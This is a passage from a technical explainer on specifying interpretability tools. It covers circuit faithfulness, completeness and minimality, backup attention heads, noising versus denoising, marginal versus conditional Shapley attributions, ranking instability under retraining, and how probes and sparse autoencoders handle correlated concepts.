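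A specification that requires interaction scores may also have to give up efficiency, the property that scores add up to the model's output. For the OR model, Shapley values of 0.5 and 0.5 and an interaction of −1 add up to 0, but the output is 1. *Faith-Shap* (2022) points out that the Shapley interaction index loses efficiency in this way, while the Shapley–Taylor index keeps it. On the OR model, the Shapley–Taylor index gives 1 for each input and −1 for the pair, which add up to 1.

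### Backup heads and three requirements for circuits

Researchers met the same problem inside networks when they tried to identify which parts belong to a circuit. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 Small completes the sentences about Mary and John with the name that appears only once. It traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads, components that carry information from one position in a sentence to another. Three of these, the name movers, copy the correct name to the end of the sentence.

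As a check, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all three name movers at once, using averages over sentences about unrelated names. The model's preference for the correct name fell by only 5%, because other heads that had done little of the copying compensated. They selected the eight with the most influence and called them backup name movers. They suspect that these heads arise from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them.

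A circuit can reproduce the intact model's behaviour without including the backups, so Wang and colleagues set three requirements. M is the whole model, F(C) is the average preference for the correct name when only the parts in C run normally, and C ∖ K is C without the parts in K.

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Completeness: |F(C ∖ K) − F(M ∖ K)| is small for every set K of parts in C.
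- Minimality: for every part p in C, there is a set K of other parts in C for which |F(C ∖ (K ∪ {p})) − F(C ∖ K)| is large.

For the complaint classifier, F is the score on complaints, and ablation sets a unit to zero. Unit 1 alone is faithful because it gives 0.9, as the whole network does. It is not complete, because when K is unit 1, the circuit gives 0 but the network still gives 0.9 through unit 2. Units 1 and 2 together match the network under every such removal. They are also minimal in this sense, because each makes a difference of 0.9 once the other is removed. Unit 3 never makes a difference, so adding it would violate minimality. The circuit to report is therefore units 1 and 2, the only one that meets all three requirements.

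On GPT-2 Small, the 26-head circuit reached 87% of the model's preference, and every head passed the minimality test, though some changed the result by only about 1%. Completeness held when the researchers chose K at random or removed one type of head at a time, but it failed when they searched for the worst K. The largest gap was 3.09, compared with the whole model's preference of 3.56. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so success on a sample of them is only weak evidence of completeness.

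### Corrupting a clean run and restoring a corrupted one

Researchers usually look for circuits by running a network on two texts, a clean one that produces the behaviour and a corrupted one that doesn't. For the sentence about Mary and John, the corrupted text might have "Alice" in place of the second "John". In noising, researchers start from the clean run, replace some activations with their values from the corrupted run, and see which replacements break the behaviour. In denoising, they start from the corrupted run, put in activations from the clean run, and see which ones restore the behaviour.

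*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains why noising and denoising give different results. Noising is the removal row of the table above, and denoising is the addition row. If either of two parts is enough, corrupting one leaves the other working, so noising one part at a time misses both. If the network needs both, restoring one has no effect while the other is still corrupted, so denoising one part at a time misses both.

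Denoising can also miss part of a circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head moves information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron then combines the two words. Restoring the neuron's clean output is enough to bring back "Prize", because that output already reflects everything the head did. The neuron is therefore sufficient in this experiment, even though the circuit also includes the head.

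*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the difference between noising and denoising to classify connections. It treats each component as a gate that combines its inputs. An AND gate needs all its incoming connections, an OR gate needs only one, and an ADDER gate sums them. The next table gives the paper's analysis of three kinds of search. A greedy search tries removing one connection at a time and leaves out those that seem unimportant. A learned mask optimizes which connections to keep. A gradient estimate approximates the effect of each connection while all the others stay in place.

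| Direction | Search | AND connections found | OR connections found | ADDER connections found | Faithful | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noising | Greedy or learned mask | All | One per gate | All | Yes | No |
| Noising | Gradient estimate | All | None | All | No | No |
| Denoising | Greedy or learned mask | One per gate | All | All | No | Yes |
| Denoising | Gradient estimate | None | All | All | No | No |

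A greedy noising search finds only one of the two connections in an OR because it doesn't restore connections it has removed. Removing the first has no effect, so the search drops it, and the second then becomes essential. Which one survives depends only on the order of the search. With a learned mask, it depends on the mask's starting values.

"Complete" has a weaker meaning in this table than in Wang and colleagues' definition. Chen and colleagues call a circuit complete if removing it from the model destroys the behaviour. Removing one connection of an AND gate is enough to do that, so a circuit with only that connection can count as complete even though it can't perform the task. It would fail Wang and colleagues' definition, which includes the case where K is empty and therefore requires faithfulness. Anyone who requires completeness in a specification has to state which definition they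 are using.

Chen and colleagues run both searches to separate the gates. They label a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. This rule works for the gradient estimate. With the other searches, noising keeps one OR connection that denoising also finds, so the rule would wrongly label it ADDER. The labels also depend on the sizes of the two circuits. If the noising circuit is much larger, some ADDER connections appear only there, and the rule labels them AND. They therefore give both circuits the same number of connections, an assumption they support with measurements on one task.

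They tested this approach on GPT-2 Small with three tasks: the Mary-and-John sentences, choosing a later year, and choosing between words such as "themselves" and "herself". For circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections, removing the combined circuit hurt performance more than removing a noising circuit of the same size. The results also varied less between runs. For 5,000-connection circuits on the Mary-and-John task, combining the searches cut the average number of differences between two runs by 127 with a greedy search and by about 510 with a learned mask.

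The gates also fit earlier findings about what the heads do. OR gates mostly received connections from heads that do the same job, while AND gates combined heads with different jobs. But the combined circuits were no more faithful than the noising circuits overall, and Chen and colleagues concede that this makes the combined circuits' advantage hard to demonstrate. The lack of improvement would be expected if faithfulness needs only one connection from each OR gate, and it means that a team that tests only for faithfulness has no reason to run the second search.

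### Backups that are silent until something fails

Denoising finds both sides of an OR gate only if both are active in the clean run. Suppose we rewire the complaint classifier so that unit 2 stays at 0 unless unit 1 fails on a complaint. Unit 2 is then 0 in the clean run. Corrupting it changes nothing, and copying its clean value into a corrupted run just copies a 0. Neither test finds unit 2, although it would let the classifier keep flagging complaints if unit 1 failed.

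*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that measurements of single parts in the intact model can be identical for a silent backup and a part that does nothing. The proposed method ablates each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a set of main components, and ranks candidates by how much their effect grows. In the rewired classifier, removing unit 2 has no effect at first but lowers the score by 0.9 once unit 1 is gone. For two parts, this growth is the interaction term with its sign reversed. When the removed set is larger, the growth combines every interaction that links the candidate to that set. These interactions don't have to be calculated separately, so the number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of candidates.

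Given the three name movers in GPT-2 Small, the method ranked a known backup above another head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage lowered this to about 40%, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the model is damaged. Adding the selected heads to the circuit cut its incompleteness score from 0.47 to 0.24. Some other heads still rank near the top alongside the backups. Someone also has to supply the main components, so the method completes a circuit rather than finding one from scratch.

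Redundancy in real networks is often partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite research in which backups replaced about 70% of what a missing component had contributed. If the full contribution is 1 and the backup contributes nothing while the main part works, the interaction term is 1 − 1 − 0.7 + 0 = −0.7, which is between the −1 of an OR gate and the 0 of a plain sum.

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) studies a group of six neurons associated with "an" before a vowel and tests all 64 combinations of keeping or removing them. It measures how far the model's next-word predictions move from normal, where 0 means no change. The change was 4.56 with none of the six neurons and 0.06 with all of them. Keeping one neuron alone reduced it to 0.68, and adding a second reduced it to 0.07. When the strongest neuron was missing, a few of the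 others could make up for it. The paper calls this "redundant voting" because the neurons contribute unequally but can partly replace one another. A tool required to label every group as either AND or OR would misreport this one.

### Four meanings of "minimal"

Once a tool has found a circuit that works, a specification may ask for it to contain nothing superfluous. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four versions of that requirement. In their example, a network receives x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and has six nodes:

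- node 1 computes x₂;
- nodes 2 and 3 each compute x₁;
- nodes 4 and 5 each compute x₁ ⊕ x₂;
- node 6 computes x₂ ⊕ x₂, which is always 0.

The symbol ⊕ means XOR, which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The network combines all six nodes by XOR. Pairs of identical nodes cancel, so the output is always x₂. A circuit is faithful if the nodes it keeps give x₂ for every input.

| Kind of minimality | What it requires of a faithful circuit | Example | What it still allows |
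|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of its parts breaks it | Nodes 1 to 5 | Nodes 2 to 5 are all unnecessary |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | Nodes 1, 2 and 3 | Nodes 2 and 3 can go together |
| Subset-minimal | No smaller selection of its own parts works | Nodes 2 and 4 | A smaller circuit exists elsewhere |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit anywhere has fewer parts | Node 1 | Other circuits of the same size may exist |

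Stronger forms of minimality generally require more checks. For a network with n parts, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about log n checks, and repeated passes find a locally minimal one in at most about n² checks. If adding parts never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful, a single greedy pass of n checks finds a subset-minimal one. The XOR network doesn't meet that condition, because node 1 is faithful alone but not when node 2 is added.

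Hadad and colleagues find the smallest possible circuit by using blocking sets, which are sets of parts whose removal breaks every faithful circuit. If adding parts never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful, a smallest circuit is a smallest set that includes at least one member of every blocking set, and a smallest blocking set is a smallest set that includes at least one member of every faithful circuit. In the original complaint classifier, unit 1 alone and unit 2 alone are each a smallest circuit, and the smallest blocking set is units 1 and 2 together. The student who wants the shortest account of the classifier needs a smallest circuit, while the engineer who wants to disable it needs a smallest blocking set. Finding either can take impractically long in a large network because the underlying problem is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case.

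All four of these definitions reject the circuit of units 1 and 2 because it stays faithful when either unit is removed, but Wang and colleagues' definition accepts it. No circuit for this classifier can therefore meet a specification that requires both completeness and any of these four kinds of minimality, judged by faithfulness alone. The specification should use Wang and colleagues' definition or apply the minimality test to a condition that includes completeness.

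Hadad and colleagues also prove that a circuit's output stays close to the network's for every small change to the input, rather than checking only a sample of changes. For a network that reads handwritten digits, the proofs took about 612 seconds per circuit, compared with 0.3 seconds for sampling. Only 19.2% of the circuits found by sampling passed the stricter test, and the proven circuits had about 16 neurons instead of 13. The experiments covered only small vision models, and current proof methods can't yet handle leading language models.

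### Checking for redundancy in two recent circuits

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked for backups directly. Their task uses unfinished sentences such as "The bridge was inspected by the", which calls for a person, and "The bridge was flooded by the", which calls for a thing or an event. In each of four language models, they found a circuit that restored at least 85% of the difference between such sentences. Removing the 20 highest-ranked connections reduced this faithfulness score to below 6%. Removing any other set of 20 that they tried left it at 58% or higher.

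They then deleted the entire circuit and repeated the search on what remained. The best new circuit restored less than 0.05% of the difference. When they deleted only the top 20 connections, the best new circuit restored between 2% and 6%.

The damage from removing 20 connections is good evidence that nothing else in these models compensates for losing all of them, but it doesn't show whether some of the 20 back each other up. The second search is harder to interpret because one of the highest-ranked connections carries the input into an early layer, and a backup further on might depend on that same connection. Deleting it would then disable both the main route and the backup. Punzo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out redundancy spread over many connections.

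In other circuits, no single part seems to matter much, but not necessarily because of redundancy. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) examines how language models learn arbitrary labels from examples in a prompt, such as "bar" for complaints and "foo" for compliments. Its measure is the margin, the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the wrong one. In the model Qwen3-4B, about ninety "reader" heads find examples that match the new sentence and copy their labels. Removing any one reader lowered the margin by at most 0.09, while removing twenty together lowered it by 0.74. Removing twenty random heads made almost no difference.

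This pattern could come from backups or from a sum of many small contributions, and Gao and Gao's other results favour the sum. No head directly adds more than 0.2 to the margin, so a margin of 1.3 needs at least seven heads. When they removed seventeen of the twenty readers and multiplied the output of the remaining three by four, they recovered only part of the lost margin, so the three don't carry everything the others do. Gao and Gao say their account departs from minimality, and they report groups of heads instead of a smallest set. They did not run Wang and colleagues' minimality test, which would have shown whether a reader matters more once others are missing.

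The results of the faithfulness tests depended heavily on the replacement values. When averages from ordinary text replaced all other heads' outputs, the named circuit did no better than a random one. With values from matching prompts, an expanded circuit of 79 heads kept about 60% of the margin and clearly beat random heads.

### Which report to ask for

When parts are redundant, a specification can require the tool to identify one sufficient set, every sufficient set, or the type of gate that joins the parts.

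| Report | For the original complaint classifier | Suitable use | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sufficient set | "Unit 1" | A short account of how the network can do the task | One search; proving that no smaller set exists may be impractical |
| All minimal sufficient sets | "Unit 1; unit 2" | An audit that must find every route to a decision | The list can double in length with each redundant pair |
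| Gate type | "Units 1 and 2, joined by OR" | Predicting what happens if someone removes or edits a part | Noising and denoising, plus a further search for silent backups |

If a task needs ten steps and either of two parts can perform each step, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal sufficient sets. A report of gate types describes the same network as ten OR gates joined by an AND. This description is shorter than a list of the sets, and it shows the engineer that disabling both parts of any one step is enough to stop the behaviour.

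An engineer who asks a tool for gate types needs a rule for partial compensation, where one unit makes up only some of the loss from removing the other. For example, the specification could say: "Report two units as joined by OR if either alone preserves at least 90% of the score under zero ablation and removing both brings it below 10%. Otherwise, report the score with each unit removed and with both removed." Under this rule, the tool would report units 1 and 2 as joined by OR. If a backup made up only 70% of the loss, the tool would report the scores instead.

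## Correlated inputs: how to divide credit between inputs that vary together

Suppose a model receives two numbers, a and b, outputs a, and never reads b. In the data, each number has a standard Gaussian distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), and the correlation between them is r. When both numbers are 1, the output is 1, compared with an average output of 0. Like "waiter" in the restaurant reviews, b carries information about the output without affecting it, so someone who knows only that b is 1 expects an output of r. Whether b gets credit for this depends on how the value function fills in missing inputs.

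### Marginal and conditional value functions

The marginal value function fills in missing inputs from their usual distribution, whatever the known inputs are. The conditional value function fills them in from the distribution they have when the known inputs take their actual values:

marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

conditional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S]

Here x_S stands for the known values, X_R for the remaining inputs, which vary, and E for the average. Many papers call the marginal version "interventional" and the conditional version "observational".

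| Value function | v(none) | v(a) | v(b) | v(ab) | Credit to a | Credit to b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0 | 1 | r | 1 | 1 − r/2 | r/2 |

With the conditional version, b contributes r if it is added before a and nothing if it is added after, so its Shapley value is r/2. At r = 0.8, a gets 0.6 and b gets 0.4. If b were −1 instead of 1, the output would still be 1, but a would get 1.4 and b would get −0.4.

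The conditional version therefore violates the dummy axiom for the model's own inputs, as it did in the insurance example, where the model did not use the red-car input.

In a linear model, the marginal attribution of an input is its coefficient times its distance from the mean, however strongly the inputs are correlated. Conditional attributions move closer together as the correlation rises. For the model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, with every input equal to 1 and a mean of 0, the attributions are 1, 2 and 3 if the inputs are independent. If x₂ and x₃ have correlation ρ, their conditional attributions are 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2, which both equal 2.5 when ρ is 1.

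### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the marginal version is the right one. They use the distinction from causal inference between seeing a value and setting it. We learn something about a when we see that b is 1, but a doesn't change when we set b to 1 in the model's input. An attribution describes how the inputs affect the output, so it should depend on setting them. This requires no theory of what causes what in the world, because a program's inputs always cause its output.

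Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional value function but approximated it with the marginal one, which is easier to compute. Others then looked for better approximations. Janzing and colleagues think the original approximation was correct and the later work was a mistake. They also report smaller errors for marginal attributions in experiments on linear models. But they measured error against each input's coefficient times its distance from its mean, which is the marginal answer, so the experiments could not have favoured the conditional version.

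Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither marginal nor conditional attributions are right for every use. They describe marginal attributions as true to the model and conditional ones as true to the data. In one experiment, they trained a model on records from LendingClub, an online lender, to predict which borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the inputs by attribution and reset them to their averages one at a time. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. The marginal ranking was guaranteed to do better, because the model's score is linear and an input's marginal attribution is exactly the change in score from resetting it. But the experiment does show that conditional attributions could lead applicants to work on something the model ignores.

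To test attributions for scientific discovery, Chen and colleagues used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. They simulated a drug response as the summed activity of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one input from a correlated group and drop the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal one because it also gave credit to genes that the lasso had dropped, so a biologist choosing genes to test would prefer it. However, marginal attributions worked about as well when the researchers replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weight over correlated inputs. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional attributions took six hours.

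Conditional attributions are also better suited to suggesting candidates than to confirming a discovery. Reyero Lobo and colleagues simulated an outcome that depends on only one of two inputs whose correlation is 0.6, and the irrelevant input still received credit. But they don't think everyone should discount overlapping inputs. The number of rooms in a house and its floor area carry much of the same information about its price. Someone who wants to know what each adds beyond the other should discount both, but someone who only wants useful predictors should not.

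An engineer debugging a model usually needs the marginal version, which shows whether the model responds to b. For an auditor, the choice depends on what "using" an input means. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement. When they added body mass index to the inputs to be explained, conditional attributions gave it credit even though the model never received it. They suggest that this could reveal a model that relies on proxies for a sensitive input its developers left out. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that it could also lead an auditor to conclude wrongly that a model reads a sensitive input. Their diabetes model didn't use seven of its ten inputs, but conditional attributions gave these credit too. The audit's specification should therefore state whether the auditor wants to know if the model reads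 an applicant's sex or if its output varies with sex.

### Inputs that could never occur

Marginal filling can combine values that never occur together, such as ten rooms and the floor area of a studio flat. The model's output for such a house depends on how the model happens to extrapolate beyond its training data.

Suppose a and b are always equal in the data. The models a and 11a − 10b then give the same output for every real case. When both inputs are 1, the marginal attributions to a and b are 1 and 0 for the first model and 11 and −10 for the second. The conditional attributions are 0.5 and 0.5 for both models. An engineer who wants to know what happens if a sensor fails and a no longer equals b needs the marginal attributions. Someone who wants to understand ordinary predictions does not, because the 11 and −10 describe the model's behaviour on inputs that never occur in the data.

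The main objection to marginal attributions is that they can be implausibly large for highly correlated inputs. Sarpong and Commey attribute this objection to Aas, Jullum and Løland, who therefore prefer conditional attributions for risk management.

The conditional version avoids impossible inputs but is hard to estimate. Sundararajan and Najmi consider a case in which each value appears nowhere else in the dataset. Any one of these values identifies the case, so all inputs get equal attributions, whatever the model does. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data produced this result. Averaging over similar cases helps, but Sundararajan and Najmi found no clear rule for how similar the cases should be.

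*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) still describes the choice as unsettled, and notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP (SHAP for decision trees) default to the marginal version. Asking users which attributions they find clearest won't settle it either. The analysts in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) gave the highest clarity rating to a variant that draws each missing input separately, which produces impossible inputs even more often than the usual marginal version does.

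Another approach uses knowledge of causes in the world. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) accounts for how setting one input would change the others, and separates an input's direct and indirect effects. If b causes a in the Gaussian example, setting b to 1 raises the expected value of a to r, so b gets r/2, all for its indirect effect. If a causes b, or something else causes both, setting b doesn't change a, so b gets 0. This approach suits questions about changing things in the world, if someone can supply the causal relationships.

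### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

If a and b are nearly identical, one training run may produce a model that outputs a and another a model that outputs b, with almost the same accuracy. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no ranking of inputs can then meet three requirements that each seem reasonable. The paper ranks inputs by their importance to a whole model, such as the average absolute SHAP value over a dataset.

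- Faithful: if an input is more important than another in a model, the ranking for that model puts it higher.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that training could produce.
- Full: for any two inputs, the ranking puts one above the other. Caraker and colleagues say "complete", which here has nothing to do with efficiency or backups in circuits.

To prove this, take one model in which a is more important and another in which b is. A full ranking must put one of the two inputs first, say a. A stable ranking then puts a first for both models. But a faithful ranking must put b first for the second model, which is a contradiction. The same argument works if the ranking puts b first.

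The proof assumes only that training can produce two such models, which Caraker and colleagues call the Rashomon property. Correlation between inputs makes such pairs of models likely. If two inputs are interchangeable in the data, swapping their roles in a trained model gives an equally accurate model with the opposite order.

Conditional attributions can still reverse the ranking of a and b while barely changing themselves. When a = b = 1 and r = 0.99, inputs a and b get 0.505 and 0.495 for the model a, and 0.495 and 0.505 for the model b. If a tool's explanations must be stable, its specification could therefore require attributions within a stated tolerance instead of a ranking.

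In a survey of 77 public datasets, Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68%. They think the true share is higher, because the survey had little statistical power to detect mild instability. However, their experiments generally changed the test data along with the random seed, which can exaggerate instability. When they kept the test data fixed for a breast cancer dataset, the share of unstable pairs of inputs fell from 37% to 23%. Highly correlated inputs could still keep a stable order if one was clearly more important. In the same dataset, one such pair with correlation 0.82 changed order in only 2% of comparisons between runs, whereas measures of perimeter and area with correlation 0.98 changed order in 48%.

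Caraker and colleagues also estimate how severe the problem is, but those results need much stronger assumptions. The claim that ranking two correlated inputs is a coin flip requires them to be equally important on average. For gradient-boosted trees, which are many small decision trees trained in sequence, they predict that the input chosen first will be 1/(1 − ρ²) times as important as an input whose correlation with it is ρ. This assumes that importance is proportional to how often the trees split on an input, and that the numbers of splits follow a particular formula. At ρ = 0.9, the predicted ratio is 5.26, but the measured ratios of splits were between 1.30 and 2.49, depending on tree depth. They describe the ratio formula as an order-of-magnitude prediction. They verified their proofs with the proof checker Lean, which shows that the results follow from the axioms but not that real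 trees satisfy those axioms.

Their remedy replaces the full ranking with one that allows ties. They train at least 25 models with different random seeds, average each input's importance, and report a tie when a statistical test can't separate two inputs. On simulated data, averaging 25 models reduced changes of order to below 1%. The order of the perimeter and area measures still differed between averages of 25 models 29.8% of the time. The paper reports no differences between averages of 50, but there were only 50 models in total, so these averages presumably all used the same ones. The paper's formula gives about 120 as the number of models needed for this pair.

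An average over models also describes what training tends to produce, which may differ from the deployed model. Caraker and colleagues worry that a lender's letter to a refused applicant could cite income as the reason if the model was trained with one random seed, and debt if it was trained with another. But if the two models rely on different inputs, the letters should differ. Stability under retraining is a sensible requirement for conclusions about the data or the training procedure, but for an explanation of one model's decision, it can conflict with telling the applicant why they were refused.

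### When one input becomes a copy of another

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose an axiom for inputs that carry the same information, such as a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. They model a near-copy as

x_j = αx_i + √(1 − α²) Z

where Z is independent noise. As α approaches 1, x_j becomes a copy of x_i. The axiom compares two explanations. One comes from running the tool with both inputs and deleting the entry for x_j, and the other from merging the inputs before running the tool. The difference between the explanations must shrink to 0 as α approaches 1.

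SHAP fails this axiom because it divides credit between the copies. In the model a + b, with both inputs equal to 1 and a baseline of 0, each input gets 1, so deleting the entry for b leaves 1. Merging the copies leaves one input, which must get 2 to satisfy efficiency. Any method that satisfies efficiency and gives identical inputs equal credit will fail in the same way. Part of the problem is therefore the rule that deletes the copy's entry, because adding the two entries would give the required 2.

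However, adding the entries doesn't always work. In an OR model with inputs a and c, each gets 1/2. If we add b, a copy of a, any of the three inputs is enough, and each gets 1/3. Duplicating a column of the table has raised the total credit for the same information from 1/2 to 2/3.

Sengupta and colleagues also score how stable an explanation is, using 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average change in the explanation under small changes such as adding a near-copy. They intend the score to accompany tests of faithfulness. The score cannot replace those tests, because a tool that returned the same list for every input would get a perfect 1.

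### Scoring groups of inputs

A tool can avoid dividing credit between correlated inputs by giving them one score as a group. In the Gaussian example, the group of a and b gets 1 with either value function. The same is true for the model 11a − 10b when a and b are always equal. If the groups are independent, the marginal and conditional value functions agree on the group scores, because knowing one group reveals nothing about the others. Filling in whole groups also avoids impossible combinations of values within a group.

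Two theorems in *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) support group scores, but for inputs that the function multiplies together, whether or not they vary together in the data. The paper calls such inputs correlated. Its test adds a set of inputs to an all-zero baseline and compares the change in output with the sum of the scores of all groups inside the set.

In the insurance model 2a + ab, separate scores for a and b can't match the changes from adding a, adding b and adding both, but a score of 2 for a alone and 1 for the pair can. You et al. prove that for certain functions with two overlapping products, one score per input always leaves some error. In their calculations, the smallest possible total error grew exponentially with the number of inputs. They also prove that for any polynomial with m terms, scoring at most m groups of inputs can eliminate the error.

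These theorems don't show that statistically correlated inputs need group scores. In the model that outputs a, separate scores of 1 and 0 pass the test perfectly at any correlation. The method in *Sum-of-Parts* learns its groups by training for accurate predictions, so its groups may not match the groups of correlated inputs in the data. It combines the original model's predictions from each group into a new model, and the scores explain that model.

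Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest a way to explore groups of statistically correlated inputs. They start with the input of interest, add the remaining input most correlated with the group, and repeat, plotting the group's importance at each step. This avoids choosing one cutoff for what counts as correlated.

A group score can't show an auditor whether a model uses an applicant's sex or a job title that usually goes with it. A specification can ask for both group and individual scores: "For inputs with correlation above 0.9, give the group's total. List each input's marginal attribution separately, and state that it may change if the model is retrained."

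### Correcting importance for correlation

Verdinelli and Wasserman would rather keep a score for each input and remove the effect of correlation from it. They start with LOCO ("leave out covariates"), which measures how much prediction error increases without an input and which they prefer to Shapley values. Suppose inputs a and b each have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is r, and the outcome is a plus noise. Without a, the best prediction is rb, and the average squared error rises by 1 − r², or 0.36 at r = 0.8. As b becomes a copy of a, the LOCO score for a falls to 0, even though the outcome still depends on a. They call this correlation distortion. Shapley values don't solve the problem, because if the outcome depends on one of d identical inputs, each gets only 1/d of the credit.

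They therefore ask what the score would be if the input of interest, w, were independent of the other inputs, z:

∬ (μ(w, z) − μ₀(z))² p(w) p(z) dw dz / Var(w)

Here μ(w, z) is the expected outcome, μ₀(z) is its average over all values of w, and p(w) and p(z) are the probability densities of w and z. In the example, this corrected score is 1 for a and 0 for b at any correlation below 1.

The correction brings back the problem of impossible inputs. To estimate the correction, a researcher combines the value of w from one case with the values of z from another, and some of these combinations never occur in the data. The fitted model has to extrapolate to them. In one simulation, another input was roughly 3w², and the corrected score was much too small. Verdinelli and Wasserman call the correction a Faustian bargain because it replaces one kind of bias with another.

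As a compromise, they recommend dividing the ordinary LOCO score by the part of the input's variance that the other inputs can't predict. For input a in the example, this gives 0.36/0.36 = 1. In any linear model, the result is the square of the input's coefficient. The calculation uses only combinations of inputs that occur in the data. Some distortion remains in nonlinear models.

If a and b are exact copies, the compromise becomes 0/0. Verdinelli and Wasserman think it makes sense then to say that the data can't determine the input's importance. A specification for such a tool should let it return that answer instead of requiring a number.

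## Correlated concepts: what a probe or a dictionary should report

Correlation between inputs affects how an attribution tool divides credit, but correlation between concepts can change which directions a probe or an SAE finds. A specification can require a separate direction for each concept, no matter how often the concepts occur together, or it can let the tool merge them.

Reporting a separate direction for each concept is the better default, because people usually apply these tools to new text, where one concept may appear without the other. But some datasets have too few examples of either concept alone to tell the two apart, and some networks don't represent them separately.

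### When two concepts always occur together

If past tense and food always occur together in the reviews, the complaint classifier's units 3 (tense) and 4 (food) are either both 0 or at 0.7 and 0.5. A linear probe for past tense, with weights w₃ and w₄, is perfect on such reviews whenever

0.7w₃ + 0.5w₄ = 1

Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this equation. They disagree about "The soup is cold", which mentions food in the present tense.

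| w₃ | w₄ | Output on past-tense reviews | Output for "The soup is cold" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.43 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.83 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.42 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Only the first probe reads tense alone. More reviews of the same kind would not help identify it, and neither would labels, because every sentence has the same label for tense as for food. Mueller, Lee and colleagues note in *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) that no method can separate completely correlated concepts without further assumptions. In theory, a couple of examples in which the concepts differ are enough to separate them. Here, adding "The soup is cold" to the training data gives a second equation, 0.5w₄ = 0, which only the first probe satisfies.

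If two concepts always occur together but vary independently in strength, their activations cover part of a plane instead of a line. This shows that there are two directions, but not which two. A reader's comment on *sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy*, a LessWrong post, points out that infinitely many pairs of perpendicular directions span the same plane.

The missing information can come from other text or from a person. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment, SHIFT, in which a classifier learned to predict people's professions from data where gender matched profession perfectly. A person inspected the SAE latents that the classifier relied on and removed those that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced test data, accuracy for the group it classified least accurately rose from 24.4% to 76.0% with one language model and from 18.2% to 50.0% with another. Removing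 the same number of random latents made almost no difference. The classifier's training data alone could not have produced this improvement, which also required latents that already distinguished gender from profession and a person who knew which to remove.

### Networks that place correlated concepts close together

A network may itself represent correlated concepts with similar directions. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small networks to compress a record of which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage, and then to rebuild it. Before a final step that sets negative values to zero, the rebuilt value for word i is

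‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σⱼ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ fⱼ + bᵢ

Here fᵢ is 1 if word i is in the passage and 0 otherwise, wᵢ is the word's direction, and bᵢ is a constant. The sum covers all other words, and ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ measures how much two directions overlap. If the directions for "December" and "Christmas" overlap, the presence of "December" raises the rebuilt value for "Christmas". This helps because the two words often occur together, whereas between unrelated words it would be noise. When the networks had only 200 dimensions for the 10,000 words, the directions formed clear clusters by meaning. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and returned when training penalized large weights.

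A tool that must return perpendicular directions would misdescribe such a network. Shi and colleagues therefore argue that we must say what a tool should describe, the concepts in the data or the network's own representation, before we can call a merged latent an error. A tool that explains the mechanism should describe the network's representation. A researcher can test whether a network separates tense from food by running it on sentences that have only one of the two. On these sentences, the complaint classifier activates either unit 3 or unit 4 but not both, so the tool should report two directions.

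### Generated sentences with known concepts

Mueller and colleagues tested how well probes and SAEs separate concepts at different levels of correlation. They used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, and labelled each for four concepts:

- voice: active or passive;
- tense: present or past;
- sentiment: positive, neutral or negative;
- domain: news, science, fantasy or other.

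For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is in the active voice and present tense, has positive sentiment, and is about science. One experiment correlated science with positive sentiment by including more sentences that had both, with the correlation set at values from 0 to 1. A second experiment did the same with past tense and passive voice. In the test sentences, the concepts varied independently.

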